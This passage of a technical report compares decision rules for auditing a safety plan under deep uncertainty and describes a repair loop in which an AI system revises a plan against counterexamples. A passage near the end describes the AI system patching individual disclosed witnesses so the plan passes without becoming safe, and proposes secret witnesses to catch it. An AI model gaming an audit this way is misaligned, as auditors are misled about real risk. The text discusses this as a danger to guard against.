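| Third channel | 18 | 6 | Baseline | 5.7 |
| Reduced output | 25 | 13 | Moderate departure | 9.3 |
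| Closure | 12 | 11 | Never | 12 |

### Maximin and minimax regret

*Maximin* means choosing the option with the best worst case, which here is closure because it never loses more than 12. The rule gives an answer, so it isn't paralysing, but the answer depends entirely on the most extreme assumptions the panel admitted. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object that rules of this kind give extreme views too much power. A policy that does very slightly better in the extreme cases can be chosen over one that does much better in moderate cases.

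*Minimax regret* compares each option's loss with that of the best option under the same assumptions. The difference is the option's regret, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Under the severe departure, the third channel loses 18 and closure loses 12, so the third channel has a regret of 6. If the baseline is right, closure has a regret of 11 because the owner would have given up a good plant unnecessarily. This rule is a better reply to Sunstein than maximin because it judges doing nothing and refusing the plan in the same way as every other option.

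A weakness of the rule is that its result depends on which options are listed. Imagine a fifth option that loses 30 under the first two sets of assumptions and only 3 under the severe one. Nobody using the rule would choose it, since its largest regret is 29. But adding it raises the third channel's regret under the severe departure to 15, while closure's largest regret stays at 11, so the rule now favours closure. Someone who wants the plant closed could therefore get that result by adding an option, so the regulator should fix the list of options in advance, as it does the ranges.

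### How wrong can the model be?

*Info-gap* decision theory, which Ben-Haim developed, is meant for cases where nobody can say how large the error in a model might be. The analyst first decides what outcome is acceptable, then asks how far the assumptions can move from the best available model before the outcome stops being acceptable. In this report's notation, the robustness of plan π is

the largest α for which H(π, a) ≤ h for every a within distance α of a₀.

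This resembles the flip distance, but it measures how far the assumptions move instead of how many change. For the plant, suppose all four assumptions may move up to a fraction α of the way from their baselines to their upper ends. The plan stays within the limit for α up to about 38%.

Sniedovich (2012) argues that a measure like this, which mathematicians call a radius of stability, is unsuitable for severe uncertainty. It searches outwards from a single model that may be badly wrong, so it explores only that model's neighbourhood. *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* adds that the method is just a simple case of maximin. Ben-Haim replies that every theory of robustness starts from the analyst's models. He argues that large robustness justifies confidence far from the model, while small robustness shows that confidence is justified only nearby.

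Ben-Haim is right that the number is informative, but Sniedovich's objection is particularly serious for a certificate because the analysis starts from the developer's own baseline, which for the plant was safer than more than 99% of the combinations in its original ranges. Info-gap also doesn't avoid disputes over ranges, because someone has to decide how to compare an error in b with an error in r. If the owner halved the range for b, the robustness of the same plan would rise from 38% to 49%. In the invented table, reduced output wins because it tolerates a moderate departure, although it loses more than the third channel under a severe one.

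### Weighting assumptions by plausibility

The last rule is to weight the losses by the probability of each set of assumptions and choose the plan with the lowest average loss. With weights of 90%, 8% and 2%, the unchanged plan is best. With 60%, 30% and 10%, the third channel is best, with an average loss of 8.1 against 8.8. This rule is the natural choice when good data determine the weights, but under deep uncertainty, people who disagree about the plan will end up arguing about the weights instead.

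A compromise, in the spirit of the Bayesian harm bound, is to drop assumptions with too little weight and plan for the worst of the rest. If the 2% case is dropped, reduced output has the smallest worst-case loss. A regulator who refuses to assign weights may still use them implicitly. For example, preferring the plan that does acceptably in the most scenarios in effect gives every scenario the same weight. Mogensen and Thorstad raise this worry about robust decision making, though they think it may have an answer.

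A regulator's reason for worrying about the worst case also matters. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes ambiguity aversion, which means deciding pessimistically because nobody can assign sharp probabilities, from risk avoidance, which means giving bad outcomes extra importance in their own right. An ambiguity-averse regulator should become more willing to approve the plan as maintenance records accumulate and the probabilities sharpen. A risk-avoidant one might refuse even if everyone agreed on the probabilities.

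For most audits, minimax regret seems the best starting point for choosing between the responses, because it accounts for both the witnesses and what is lost by refusing. It shouldn't replace the safety limit, because an option with low regret can still break that limit. A regulator that chooses such an option has to say openly that it is accepting the breach because the alternatives are worse.

### Minimax regret in climate policy

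In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) applied minimax regret to models that weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Experts disagree about both the structure of these models and the numbers in them. The researchers built 100 models by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions with two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of economic damage.

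For each model, they calculated the path of emission cuts that would be best if that model were right. They then calculated the regret of each of these 100 policies in all 100 models. The policy with the smallest maximum regret reaches full decarbonisation in 2050. A policy that maximises average welfare, with equal weight on every model, does so nearly thirty years later.

Under the minimax-regret policy, the highest expected warming ranges from 1.8°C to 2.6°C across the models. Across all the policies, it ranges from 1.8°C to 5°C.

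The result arises because exceeding the best policy's emissions by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon causes, on average, about four times as much regret as falling short by the same amount, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. The worst cases mostly come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, instead of reducing output one year at a time. Minimising the average regret also leads to 2050, so the choice of date doesn't depend only on the most extreme case.

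An auditor would ask whether the researchers explored damages and costs equally. They used five damage estimates from four lines of research, but both cost versions come from one earlier model and differ only in when it becomes possible to remove more carbon than people emit. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge this gap. If cutting emissions rapidly could cost far more than that model allows, some of the missing cost models would add regret to policies that do so. The policies also can't change as people learn more, which matters because a regulator can often approve a plan now and revise it later.

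### The repair loop

If the regulator wants a better plan, the developer can use the witnesses to make one. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) recommends this approach, which it calls adversarial, when a planner can't handle all the possible scenarios at once. Applied to an audit, the loop is:

1. Start a list of assumption sets that the plan must survive, containing only the baseline.
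2. Have the AI system write a plan that meets the limit under everything on the list.
3. Run the verifier, then search the whole assumption space for a witness against the new plan.
4. If the search finds one, add it to the list and return to step 2.
5. If it finds none, stop.

The plant's worst case with two channels is 4.65×10⁻⁴. Suppose the AI system adds a third, independent channel that fails one time in ten. All three must then fail before the operators are needed, so the worst case falls by a factor of ten to 4.65×10⁻⁵, just under the limit.

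But the repair has added assumptions that weren't in the original table, including the failure probability of the new channel. If the channel may fail one time in five, the worst case is 9.3×10⁻⁵ and the verdict flips again. Any failure probability above about 10.8% is enough to flip it.

Independence is a more fragile assumption. With the other assumptions at their upper ends and the third channel otherwise failing one time in ten, the plan becomes unsafe if just 1% of the events that disable the first two channels together also disable the third. The new channel might also cause false alarms, and restarting the plant after each one could cause more upsets. An 8% increase in L would break the limit.

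| Third channel | Worst case, events per year | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65×10⁻⁴ | 930% |
| Fails 1 time in 10, independent | 4.65×10⁻⁵ | 93% |
| Fails 1 time in 5, independent | 9.3×10⁻⁵ | 186% |
| Fails 1 time in 50, independent | 9.3×10⁻⁶ | 19% |
| Fails 1 time in 50, and in 10% of the events that disable the other two | 4.85×10⁻⁵ | 97% |

The last two rows show the value of repairing with a margin. A channel that fails at most one time in 50 leaves room for modest dependence. It is also fairly easy to test, since engineers can trigger it on purpose, whereas they have to wait for shared failures.

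### Which witness should the planner repair first?

The choice of witness affects how long the loop takes. Suppose the auditor gives the AI system only the witness with b = 0.1 and r = 0.5. A crude third channel that fails four times in ten would pass, at 4.3×10⁻⁵. The next search would find a worst case of 1.86×10⁻⁴, and the AI system would have to start again. If the auditor had supplied the worst case first, the AI system would have needed a much better channel from the start.

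Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied a similar loop for neural networks, where a counterexample is an input on which the network breaks its specification. They proved that the loop ends for some simple models, such as linear regression, when every counterexample is the worst one available. They also proved that it can go on forever if the counterexamples are arbitrary or the inputs are unbounded. They did not settle whether the loop ends for neural networks with bounded inputs.

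In their experiments, however, taking the first counterexample found was consistently faster. Looking for the worst one often meant fewer rounds, but each round usually took so much longer that this saved no time. An auditor could therefore take the first counterexample found in the early rounds and search for the worst one once the plan seems nearly ready.

### When should the loop stop?

If the list of combinations is finite and the planner always succeeds, the loop must end, because each round adds a new combination. With continuous ranges, the AI system might only just repair each witness, and the next search could find another very close by. One remedy is to require the plan to keep harm below, say, 80% of the limit on every known witness. If the rate at which harm changes with the assumptions is bounded, each repair then also protects a region around the witness, and a finite number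 of such regions covers any bounded space. This argument fails if every repair adds new assumptions, because the space keeps growing.

In *Reducing the set of considered scenarios in robust optimization*, Bengtsson (2025) used a similar loop to plan proton therapy for six lung cancer patients. Each plan had to work in 210 scenarios, which combined ten phases of breathing, seven positions of the patient and three values for tissue density. Adding scenarios only when the plan did poorly in them cut the computing time by at least half compared with planning for all 210 from the start.

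Bengtsson also defines a *robustness gap*, which measures how much worse a plan scores on the full set of scenarios than on the ones used to make it. In the basic version of the loop, planning stops when this gap is small enough. For the plant with the crude third channel, the plan scores 4.3×10⁻⁵ on the witness it was built for and 1.86×10⁻⁴ on the full set, so the gap is about 1.4×10⁻⁴, nearly three times the limit.

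That kind of fitting is the main danger of the loop. Suppose a witness involves a power cut that blacks out the control room. The AI system could add a battery for the displays, and the plan would then survive that witness. But a fire in the cable room could still disable the channels and the displays together. The robustness gap reflects this only if the assumption space includes such a fire.

One protection is to keep some witnesses secret. A second group of auditors could search the original plan separately and withhold their findings until the developer submits its final version. If that version survives the disclosed witnesses but fails many of the secret ones, the AI system has probably patched individual cases. The secret set works only once, because the next plan can be fitted to the failures the developer has seen.

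Repairs can also make a plan worse in ordinary conditions. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* reports a finding by Iancu and Trichakis that planning only for the worst case can leave performance in other cases needlessly poor. It suggests planning a second time to improve the result under the baseline without worsening the worst case. If several schedules for the plant met the limit equally well, the AI system could choose the one with the fewest unnecessary shutdowns.

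The developer should also stop if a repair adds more risk than it removes, or if the AI system can't find any plan that survives the whole list. In the second case, the remaining choices are to look for evidence against a witness, accept a condition or refuse the plan. The panel should let the developer drop a witness only if new evidence makes it inadmissible.
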